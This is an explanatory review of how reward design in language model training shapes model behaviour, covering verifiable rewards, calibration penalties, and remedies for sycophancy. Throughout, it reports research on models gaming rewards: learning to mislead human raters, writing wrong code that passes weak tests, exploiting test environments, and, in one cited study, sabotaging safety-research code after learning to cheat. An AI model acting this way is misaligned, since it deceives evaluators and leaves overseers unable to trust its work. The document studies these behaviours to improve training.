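The Allen Institute for AI gave the method its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when it released its Tulu 3 models in late 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularized it a few months later with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning by mid-2025 gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which trains models on questions about time, builds on that design and uses fixed rules because reward models are easy to exploit. An answer gets 0.5 for putting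 the reasoning and the final answer in the marked places, and up to 1 for the answer itself.

### Approval without correctness

The best-known evidence against training on ratings comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks where they could establish the right answer independently. In the reading task, the policy model picks one of two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argues for it. In the programming task, it writes a program, and tests (34 per problem on average) show whether the program works.

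The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model for each task without rewarding true correctness. For reading, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's evaluations of arguments on this task and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. They observed that most people check code by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts agreed with another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

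Raters then judged outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. The 35 readers were experienced native English speakers and had three minutes for each answer. The 10 programmers were students who knew Python. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
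|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three runs. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as right, measured here only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Suppose half the answers are right and raters accept 70% of those. If the false-positive rate rises from 41% to 65%, the share of approved answers that are right falls from 63% to 52%, barely above the 50% that raters would get by approving everything.

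The outputs had changed, while the raters remained careful. They spent their full three minutes on answers both before and after training, and slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Before training, the model often argued for both answers at once or invented evidence unrelated to the question. Afterwards its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence looked relevant. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. One passed all of its rater's tests but only 27% of the full set.

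In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report an experiment that rewarded true correctness instead. The reading model earned a reward only for the right choice, and the programming model only for passing every test. On the 160 questions that raters judged, correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate grew much less than in the main experiment. Raters of the programs also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

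The reading result is less encouraging. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model chose the right answer more often but didn't learn to explain it well, and raters tended to mark themselves as unsure. Without a good explanation, a user would also have difficulty deciding whether to believe an answer.

### A flaw in the reading task

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code and found that it cut stories off after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), though they averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that roughly 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough to answer the question, so the policy model could rarely work out the right answer. The reward models received none of the story, so they could score only how an argument sounded.

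Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full story available to both models. They also switched to a newer policy model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the story again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the gain. Even with the cuts, the score did not rise while accuracy fell, as it had in the original, so that pattern also depended on the older model or its prompt.

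They tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether raters would still accept the remaining wrong answers. If the appendix run used the same shortened stories, the cuts did not make learning impossible, since correctness rose in that run.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original authors, who say that cutting off text is common in reinforcement learning software and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That situation is real, and it resembles Congress's position with the military. However, their raters had the passage and could do some checking in three minutes, while the reward model could do none. The reading result is best taken as evidence about evaluators who can't verify what they read.

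The critics don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and other evidence supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after feedback training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, but empty rhetoric and unverified claims became more frequent on the Marketplace benchmark.

The programming result has held up better. The software also cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

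### When the tests are incomplete

The programming model's reward came from a program that ran two tests, not from a rater's opinion. The reward was verifiable, but the model still learned to write wrong code that people accepted. Correctness rose when the reward required passing all the tests. The study is therefore at least as good a warning about weak tests as it is about raters, the lesson people usually cite it for.

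Under the ideal training formula, this can happen without the model learning any new trick. Suppose 20% of the starting model's programs are correct, 5% are wrong but pass the available tests, and 75% are wrong and fail. A program scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and β is 4.

| Program | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 76% |
| Wrong but passes the tests | 5% | 19% |
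| Wrong and fails | 75% | 5% |

Training has nearly quadrupled the share of correct programs, but the tests now accept 78% of the wrong programs, up from 6%. The tests haven't changed. Selection has removed the errors they could catch, leaving those they couldn't. A developer who looks only at the 95% pass rate can't tell which of the passing programs are correct and which are wrong.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing the task. Influence activity continues in such cases, but the effort that might have gone into impressing a rater goes into satisfying the program that checks the work. Wang and Huang argue that tests cover a smaller share of possible failures as a model gets more tools, because tools can also fail in combination. Suppose a fifth of all pairs of tools interact. Ten tools then give at least 19 things to check, and fifty give at least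 295. With one check per tool, coverage falls from 53% to 17%. This count is too pessimistic for many tasks, because a single test of the finished work can reveal faults in many combinations.

Reward hacking may also affect a model's behavior outside the tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it did worse on tests of unrelated misconduct. For example, it cooperated with malicious requests, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation but not in longer tasks with tools. When a prompt during training described the cheating as acceptable,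 the model still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. Because the researchers told the model how to cheat and picked tasks where cheating worked, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training.

Incomplete tests also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June, the AI evaluation organization METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model exploited faults in the test environment or broke a task's rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

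| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its usual method also requires someone to decide which attempts were cheating, so some of the discretion that automatic tests remove comes back when the tests can be cheated.

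### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even a complete and accurate check can reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. A model trained or graded this way therefore never gains by admitting ignorance.

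The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do:

average score for answering = chance of being right − chance of being wrong × penalty

If the penalty for a wrong answer is t / (1 − t), answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above t. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3, and 90% for 9. (The paper gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, but the threshold for 2 is about 67%.) Kalai and colleagues want each question to include the threshold so that a model can adjust to it.

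Their argument concerns benchmarks, the public tests on which developers compete. Of ten popular ones they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Damani and colleagues make the same argument about training rewards and test it. They had a model give an answer together with its confidence, and scored the two like this:

score = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

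Here "correct" is 1 or 0. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% and 0.2 if it states 100%. Under the plain reward, it averages 0.6 either way. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

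| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| With the confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The plain reward reduced calibration error on the questions it was used for, probably because accuracy caught up with the model's high confidence. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the model became more overconfident. The confidence term corrected most of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point.

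Other researchers reward the model for abstaining. *KARL* (2026) found that right-or-wrong rewards made an eight-billion-parameter model more accurate but caused it to stop abstaining altogether. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes recent methods that give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer, and points out that each penalty trains the model for only one confidence threshold for answering.

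The right setting also varies from model to model. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" on medical multiple-choice questions cut one small model's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but the model declined 41% of the questions. The same reward made another small model decline every question, though it had answered about half of them correctly when abstaining carried a penalty. On open-ended questions the reward had little effect, because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

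### Questions without an answer key

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer that a program can look up, but people can sometimes settle the answer in advance. The answer key for Wen's reading questions came from three to five people who read the passages without a time limit. These are human judgements, but like a rubric, they were made before the answers they score. The method works for questions that can be posed as a choice between fixed options, and a policy model trained on them gets no credit for anything it adds to its choice.

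Longer answers rarely match a key word for word, so developers need a looser comparison. *When Silence Is Golden* also uses a score called ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Suppose the key to the planet question is "Venus is the hottest planet". The wrong answer "Mercury is the hottest planet" shares four of its five words and scores 0.8, while the correct answer "It's Venus" scores about 0.29. A language model can make the comparison instead, and would easily distinguish these two answers. Three of the ten benchmarks in Kalai's list use a model to decide whether an answer is equivalent to the key, but according to the paper, such graders may sometimes accept a confident wrong answer.

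A request for advice on whether to leave a job has no answer key. Developers can write a rubric or go back to raters, but both bring back some discretion. Even when developers follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's division of tasks and restrict strong training to checkable questions, the training also affects how models handle other requests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes experiments by Yin and colleagues on requests that a model should decline because it has no suitable tool. Training on school mathematics problems, with no tools involved, made models more likely to invent a tool or use the wrong one. Instructions in the prompt helped only slightly, and further training against the habit reduced it only by making the models less useful.

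## Hiding the user's opinions and framing from the evaluator

When a request has no answer key, a rater or a model has to read the answer and judge it. They need to know what the user asked, and the user's opinion usually comes in the same message, so the score can contain two parts:

score = quality of the answer + bonus for agreeing with the stated opinion

Blinding removes the second part by giving the evaluator the question without the opinion, while the policy model still receives the whole message.

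### How much a stated opinion moves the score

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that raters slightly favor responses that match the user's views. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is…"). When a reward model had preferred the right answer, a wrong suggestion made it switch in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. Hiding the suggestion from the reward model would have prevented these switches.

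Shapira and colleagues measured the same pull using what they call reward tilt, the average score of responses that agree with the user minus the average score of responses that correct the user. They gave the user a false belief either by including "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" in the question or by having the user reply to a first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The tilt was positive for the 30–40% of prompts reported earlier, and slightly more often after "Are you sure?". Rates were similar across reward models and sets of questions. Because the researchers told a model which side to take in each response, the rates show how reward models score such responses, not how often a policy model writes them.

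Shapira and colleagues show that, if a reward model can reproduce its raters' choices exactly, the direction of its tilt depends on the average log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) with which raters prefer agreement to correction. The reward model can therefore favor corrections even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten. In the tenth pair, where agreeing would be dangerous, they prefer the correction 99% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 in the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, which gives an average of about −0.1, so the reward model slightly favors corrections.

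Their penalty on agreement equals the bonus when every agreeing answer gets the same one. When scores vary, the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(average of e^(β × score) over agreeing answers / average of e^(β × score) over corrections)

If the result is negative, the penalty is zero. In the earlier example with a few charming answers, the formula gives no penalty at β = 1 and a penalty of 0.43 at β = 4, although the average agreeing answer scores well below the corrections. A developer therefore has to recalculate the penalty whenever the strength of training changes. Calculating it for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement constant on average.

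A penalty on agreement can teach the model to ignore whatever the user supplies, including good evidence. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin and Fox (2026) combine such a penalty with rewards for factual correctness, faithfulness to the provided context, consistency and resistance to pressure. They report up to 17 points less sycophancy on a benchmark where the user hints at an answer, a form of pressure that their training did not include.

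Unlike a penalty, hiding the opinion requires neither a detector of agreement nor knowledge of which beliefs are false.

### A neutral question for the evaluator

For the planet question, blinding would work like this:

1. The policy model receives the original message: "Which planet is the hottest? I'm fairly sure it's Mercury, since it's closest to the Sun."
2. It writes several answers, some naming Venus and some agreeing about Mercury.
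3. A separate language model rewrites the message as "Which planet is the hottest?"
4. The evaluator scores each answer as a reply to the rewritten question.
5. Training uses these scores to adjust how the policy model answers the original message.

Step 5 matters because the policy model has to learn how to respond when a user states an opinion. If it also received the neutral question, it would get no practice resisting pressure from the user's opinion.

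Nobody seems to have published a test in which only the evaluator receives a neutral version of the user's prompt. The evidence comes from giving neutral versions to the model that answers. According to Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Dubois and colleagues found that turning users' assertions into neutral questions reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Hong and colleagues had comparable success by putting the request in the third person. The choice between rewriting the prompt and instructing the model resembles the one Milgrom and Roberts's organizations face between cutting off communication and promising to ignore it.

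Model judges and reward models are also language models, so they probably respond the same way. Human raters may not, and this would be easy to test by showing half of them the neutral question.

### What the rewrite leaves behind

Removing the user's opinion does not remove every cue about the answer they expect. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a finding by Dubois and colleagues that sycophancy rises as the user's wording moves from a question to a statement to a firm conviction. But even a question such as "Isn't Mercury the hottest planet?" shows that the user expects a yes.

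*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) gave nine language models the same situations with different social cues added. The user sounded confident in one version, asked for reassurance in another, and was distressed in a third. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models more affirming. A rewrite of the user's message that deletes "I'm fairly sure it's Mercury" but keeps "my daughter laughed at me for saying so" would therefore leave in a cue that could make the evaluator more lenient.

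Personal stories are harder to neutralize. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrites posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, replacing the narrator with "Person A" and keeping the events the same. It compares the two versions to test whether a model's judgement depends on the user being the one involved. Removing the first person probably helps, since *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues found more sycophancy in response to first-person claims than third-person ones. But the evaluator still gets only Person A's side of the quarrel.

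The cue may also come from outside the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a user profile directly before the question and found that 14 models inappropriately agreed 7 percentage points more often. Conversations that revealed a person's personality had a similar effect, even when they came from someone other than the user. An evaluator who sees such a profile or the earlier conversation is only partly blind.

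The answer itself can also reveal the user's view. The sycophantic reply about Mercury begins by telling the user they are quite right, so an evaluator who sees only the neutral question can still work out what the user thinks. Suppose the policy model agrees about Mercury in 25 of 100 attempts, and 10 of those answers open with "You're right". Those 10 still get the bonus of 0.5, and the other 15 get nothing extra. At β = 4, agreement rises to about 54%, compared with 71% without blinding and 25% with perfect blinding. Because training favors the answers that reveal the user's view, more than four in five of the agreeing answers then open with "You're right", up from two in five.

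A developer could have the rewriting model edit the answers too, but the evaluator would then be scoring text that the policy model did not write. Corrections also reveal the user's opinion. For example, "Mercury is a natural guess because it is closer to the Sun" is a helpful start to a correction, but it shows what the user guessed. If the guess has been removed from the prompt, the evaluator may also mistake the sentence for padding, because blinding discards useful information about the user.

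### Reward models that learn to ignore the opinion

Developers can instead leave the opinion in the prompt and train the reward model not to use it. A reward model can learn to favor agreement even when raters are unbiased. Suppose raters always choose the right answer, and the reward model gives that answer a one-point lead before adding any bonus for agreeing with the user. If users are right in 80% of the training examples, agreement is good evidence of correctness, and the bonus that best predicts the raters' choices is about 0.97 points. When a user is wrong, this bonus cancels almost all of the right answer's lead.

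Paired prompts remove this pattern. Each question appears twice in the training data, once with the user favoring Mercury and once with the user favoring Venus, and Venus is the preferred answer both times. A positive bonus now improves the prediction for one prompt and worsens it by more for the other, so the best bonus is zero.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same concern about real preference data, where many of the users' claims are valid. But validity doesn't fully explain why raters favor agreement. In Chatbot Arena, raters preferred the more validating response by 14.2 percentage points when a factual claim was valid, and by 23.4 when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less validating response when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. The researchers recommend rebalancing the data by the validity of users'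 claims before training. This requires validity labels, whereas paired prompts require only that the choice stay the same when the user's opinion changes.

No published reward model seems to use pairs that differ only in the stated opinion. The nearest work is *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which adds a term to reward model training to discourage scores from depending on an irrelevant feature. Its sycophancy test combined 1,727 partly artificial examples, in which agreement and preference were linked, with Anthropic's comparisons. Policy models trained with the resulting reward model produced fewer sycophantic responses than those trained with an ordinary one.

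In December 2025, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, criticized that approach for forcing preferred and rejected responses to have similar scores, which could erase real differences in quality. Their own method uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. It pursues two aims at once:

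training objective = information about raters' choices − λ × information about the biased feature

λ sets how much weight is given to removing the bias. The researchers can't calculate the second term exactly, so they train a small extra network to predict the biased feature from the reward model's internal activity. For sycophancy, it predicts which of two responses is sycophantic. This network can find complicated relationships that a simple correlation would miss. The researchers then train the reward model to predict raters' choices while making the extra network's predictions as uninformative as possible.

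To test it, Li and colleagues added the words "Yes, you are right." to responses in 40% of a set of human comparisons, with 70% of the additions going to the preferred response. They then tested the reward models on comparisons in which only the worse response contained the phrase. An ordinary reward model picked the better response 82.6% of the time, and theirs 88.6%. An earlier method that compresses the reward model's internal information without targeting a particular bias reached 87.2%.

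The experiment differs greatly from the planet question because the added phrase had no connection to anything the user believed. A reward model could therefore learn to ignore the phrase without learning to ignore opinions. In this experiment, the researchers measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a policy model against it. Their method also requires labels for the bias and, despite the paper's title, leaves some of it in place. In their test on length, the correlation between a response's length and its score fell only from 0.53 to 0.47.

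Editing a finished reward model is less reliable. *One Bias After Another* located a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreement from disagreement, and removed it. One reward model's rate of switching to the user's wrong answer then fell from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions, but another's rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on mathematics.

### Paying less for an echo

Mytsyk and colleagues hide nothing from the policy model and rewrite nothing. They use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for surveys whose true answers nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns more when it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

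score for an answer = ln(actual share giving it / predicted share giving it)

A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The researchers treat 64 of the policy model's responses to the same prompt as the respondents, so a formula can score the responses without raters or correct answers.

Suppose the question is whether Mercury is the hottest planet, and the user has said that it is. Sixteen of the 64 responses (25%) answer "true", and every response predicts that 35% will. An answer of "true" then scores ln(25/35) = −0.34 and "false" scores ln(75/65) = 0.14, so training moves the model away from the user's view. If every response had predicted only 15%, "true" would score 0.51 and "false" −0.13, and training would reinforce repeating the user's view.

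The predictions therefore have to account for the echoing, so the second part of the score is essential. Once they do, an answer that reflects the model's own belief tends to be surprisingly common when that belief is strong. An echo lacks this advantage because it is the same whatever the model believes. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that an echo scores lower on average in a very large group, under assumptions that include treating each response as a respondent with its own private information. They do not prove that training will reduce sycophancy. If all 64 responses echo the user and predict this with certainty, they all score zero and training can't favor one over another.

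The researchers tested the method on a three-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3, with 100 true-or-false questions, each asked with and without the user's opinion.

| Training of SmolLM3 | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Uses correct answers | Computation (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | No | – |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 4% | No | 9.4 |
| Reward for correct answers | 5% | Yes | 6.9 |
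| Examples with artificial user opinions | 1% | Yes | 0.1 |

With the Bayesian Truth Serum, accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the user's opinion was present. Without the opinion, it fell by two points, which is within chance for 100 questions. When the researchers dropped the reward for accurate predictions, the model ended up giving the same answer to almost every question.

The result doesn't carry over well to other models. On three of the four others, the share of changed answers rose by no more than three points. It fell by nine points on the fourth, but the researchers chose that version of the model by hand, using the correct answers that the method is supposed to do without. Rewarding only the predictions also reduced sycophancy on SmolLM3 by almost 14 points, which the theory doesn't explain. The researchers suggest, among other untested explanations, that the prompt itself had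 an effect, since it told the model that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward.

The Bayesian Truth Serum requires a fixed set of possible answers, and it rewards the model for reporting what it believes, whether or not that is true. If a model believes that Mercury is the hottest planet, the formula cannot correct it. For that question, a verifiable reward is simpler and uses fewer resources. The method might be useful for questions with fixed options and no known answer, but the researchers tested it on questions whose answers they knew.

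### How much sycophancy comes from the evaluator

Every remedy so far acts on the score, so it can only remove sycophancy that the score produces. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured how much sycophancy that is, using three model families whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. One of their three benchmarks describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks the model which side of an argument it supports. A model answering at random would match the user's views half the time.

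| Answers matching the user's views | After learning from text | After imitating good answers | After training on preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The preference stage added 7.2 points to sycophancy for Tülu 3, about a sixth of the excess over 50% after that stage. It added 2.2 points for OLMo 3, about 7% of the excess, and nothing for SmolLM3. If hiding users' opinions only removed a bonus for agreement, it could have removed at most these amounts. Across all three benchmarks and families, the preference stage increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

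OLMo 3's largest increase came in a later training stage that used verifiable rewards. A program that only checks an answer doesn't read the user's opinions, so hiding them from it would change nothing.

Yang and colleagues also scored the training data by how strongly it activated a direction associated with sycophancy inside each model. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from the imitation stage, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference stage. Still, preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones in every family, so the preferences leaned toward sycophancy.

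This evidence doesn't rule out the evaluators as a source of sycophancy, for two reasons. First, the preference stage in these model families used methods such as direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy model to fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In reinforcement learning against a reward model, by contrast, the policy model can find new high-scoring answers. In Shapira's experiments, a model that had gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its predecessor, which had only learned by imitation. Second, as Yang and colleagues point out, larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the answers in the imitation data, so raters' habits may have entered that way.

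Other studies disagree about which stage is responsible, partly because they measure different things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish between how much a user's claim shifts a model and how strongly the model favored its answer beforehand. Suppose a model favors Venus over Mercury by 2 in log-odds, and the user's remark reduces that by 1.5. The model still answers Venus, so a test that counts changed answers detects no influence. Later training makes models favor their answers more strongly, so the count can fall even when the remark has as much effect as before.

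Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every model that had only learned from text already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to a source described as unreliable. These models rarely dropped a correct answer when the user objected, but every later version did, including those whose only further training was imitation. Yang and colleagues instead found that even the earliest versions often dropped correct answers after objections. Their objections grew stronger over four rounds and included arguments and citations, whereas Yao's gave no reason. The imitation stage is a likely source of sycophancy in both studies, and no rater compares outputs during that stage.

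### Training the policy model to answer alike

Consistency training works on the policy model directly, so it can address sycophancy from earlier stages of training. The method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) records the model's answer to a plain question, then adds a user's preference for a wrong option, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and trains the model to give the recorded answer anyway. The researchers used the current model's answers because those from an older, weaker model could teach it outdated standards and make it less capable.

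A variant trains the model's internal activity, rather than its words, to match on the two prompts. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding that the two methods reduce sycophancy by similar amounts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures a suggestion's effect as the increase in how often a model picks the suggested answer when the suggestion is added to the prompt. If a model answers Mercury 5% of the time on the plain question and 25% of the time after the user suggests it, the effect is 20 percentage points.

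Blinding and consistency training solve different parts of the problem. Using these figures with the earlier bonus of 0.5 and β = 4, and assuming that each method works perfectly, the share of answers that agree about Mercury after reinforcement learning would be:

| | Evaluator knows the opinion | Evaluator is blind to it |
|---|---|---|
| No consistency training | 71% | 25% |
| Consistency training first | 28% | 5% |

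Consistency training lowers the model's initial tendency to agree with users, but a biased score can later raise it again. Hiding the user's opinions and framing from the evaluator prevents that increase but does not reduce the initial tendency.

Consistency training also preserves whatever the model does on the plain question. A model that answers Mercury when the user hasn't suggested it will learn to answer Mercury to everyone. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites work by Africa and Mani showing that the method can worsen a model's existing misaligned behavior. Even when the recorded answer is right, the model wrote it for somebody who had not mentioned Mercury, so the answer may not explain why being closest to the Sun doesn't make a planet the hottest.

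## Removing the model's claims of confidence and correctness before rating

Hiding the user's opinion from the rater doesn't remove the policy model's own claims. The sycophantic reply about Mercury ends by citing NASA's temperature tables, and a rater who never saw the user's message will still read that citation.

An answer can contain the work itself, an argument for it, and bare assertions about it. On the planet question, the work is the name of a planet. The argument gives reasons a reader can weigh, such as the effect of a thick atmosphere. A bare assertion, such as "I have checked this" or "definitely", offers assurance but nothing to weigh. Some sentences could be either, depending on whether they give the rater something to check. A link to the right NASA table is part of the argument because the rater can open it, but a statement that NASA agrees is only an assertion.

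Developers can delete the assertions before the evaluator scores the answer. How much this helps depends on how far assertions move scores.

### Confident wording and human ratings

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In hidden instructions, they asked the models to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowd workers, who were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers also checked 300 answers for each type of error.

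| Tone of the answer | Answers in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowd workers found the fewest. Crowd workers marked errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did in assertive answers, but more than half as often in cautious ones.

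But the instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they had fewer facts to get wrong. The models also refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, against 3.5% normally, and the researchers left refusals out of the comparison. The researchers' own rates are imprecise because they come from only about 60 checked answers for each tone.

Other crowd workers rated the answers for either quality or assertiveness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation doesn't show whether assertive answers seem better or better answers seem more assertive. But raters seem to let a general impression affect specific judgements. They marked more factual errors in answers that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong question, although the question doesn't affect whether a statement is true.

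Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that raters disliked expressed doubt but did not favor expressed certainty. They searched four collections of comparisons, including Anthropic's, for phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure". Phrases of certainty appeared in 2.72% of preferred responses and 2.95% of rejected ones, and hedges appeared in 4.47% and 5.02%. In direct comparisons, hedged responses and responses with phrases of certainty each won about 9% less often than plain ones. The study compared existing texts, so hedged responses may also have been worse in other ways.

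Readers took plain statements as confident. In a separate experiment by Zhou's team, 25 people saw the opening words of answers to hard trivia questions and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time both when it expressed certainty and when it was plain, but about 10% of the time when it was hedged. Removing "definitely" from a wrong answer may therefore do little to reduce reliance on it, since "It's Mercury" already sounds sure.

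*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the work on reliance beyond English, but it covers people who use answers rather than people who rate them. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Hosking's design with human raters.

### Confident wording and automatic evaluators

Reward models can exaggerate raters' mild dislike of hedging. Zhou and colleagues tested an openly available reward model on questions about capital cities. On average it scored plain replies 4.03, replies with phrases of certainty 0.82 and hedged replies −1.86. The 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, but the difference in the rating data was small. The comparison is rough, because the replies in this test were little more than phrases such as "I think it's".

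Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took responses from a standard test set for reward models and added a line to each stating the writer's confidence as a random number from 0 to 10. When two copies of a response differed only in this number, the reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher one, whether the response was good or bad. When the researchers gave the worse of two responses a high number and the better one a low number, the models picked the worse response much more often than they had without the numbers.

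Researchers have since found the same bias in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" in front of some answers and tested five models. All five scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. Hedging the right answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

The evidence on how training affects stated confidence is less uniform. Leng and colleagues found that models trained on preferences mostly reported high confidence, while their predecessors gave a wider range of numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) mentions an earlier finding that models' stated numbers became better calibrated after feedback training.

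Model judges respond to bare assertions too. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one right and one wrong program for each. They deleted all the original comments, then inserted the comment "correct code" at the top and asked model judges whether each program worked. The results for C++ were:

| Judge | Wrong programs accepted, without → with the comment | Right programs accepted, without → with the comment |
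|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.6% → 51.0% | 89.5% → 94.8% |
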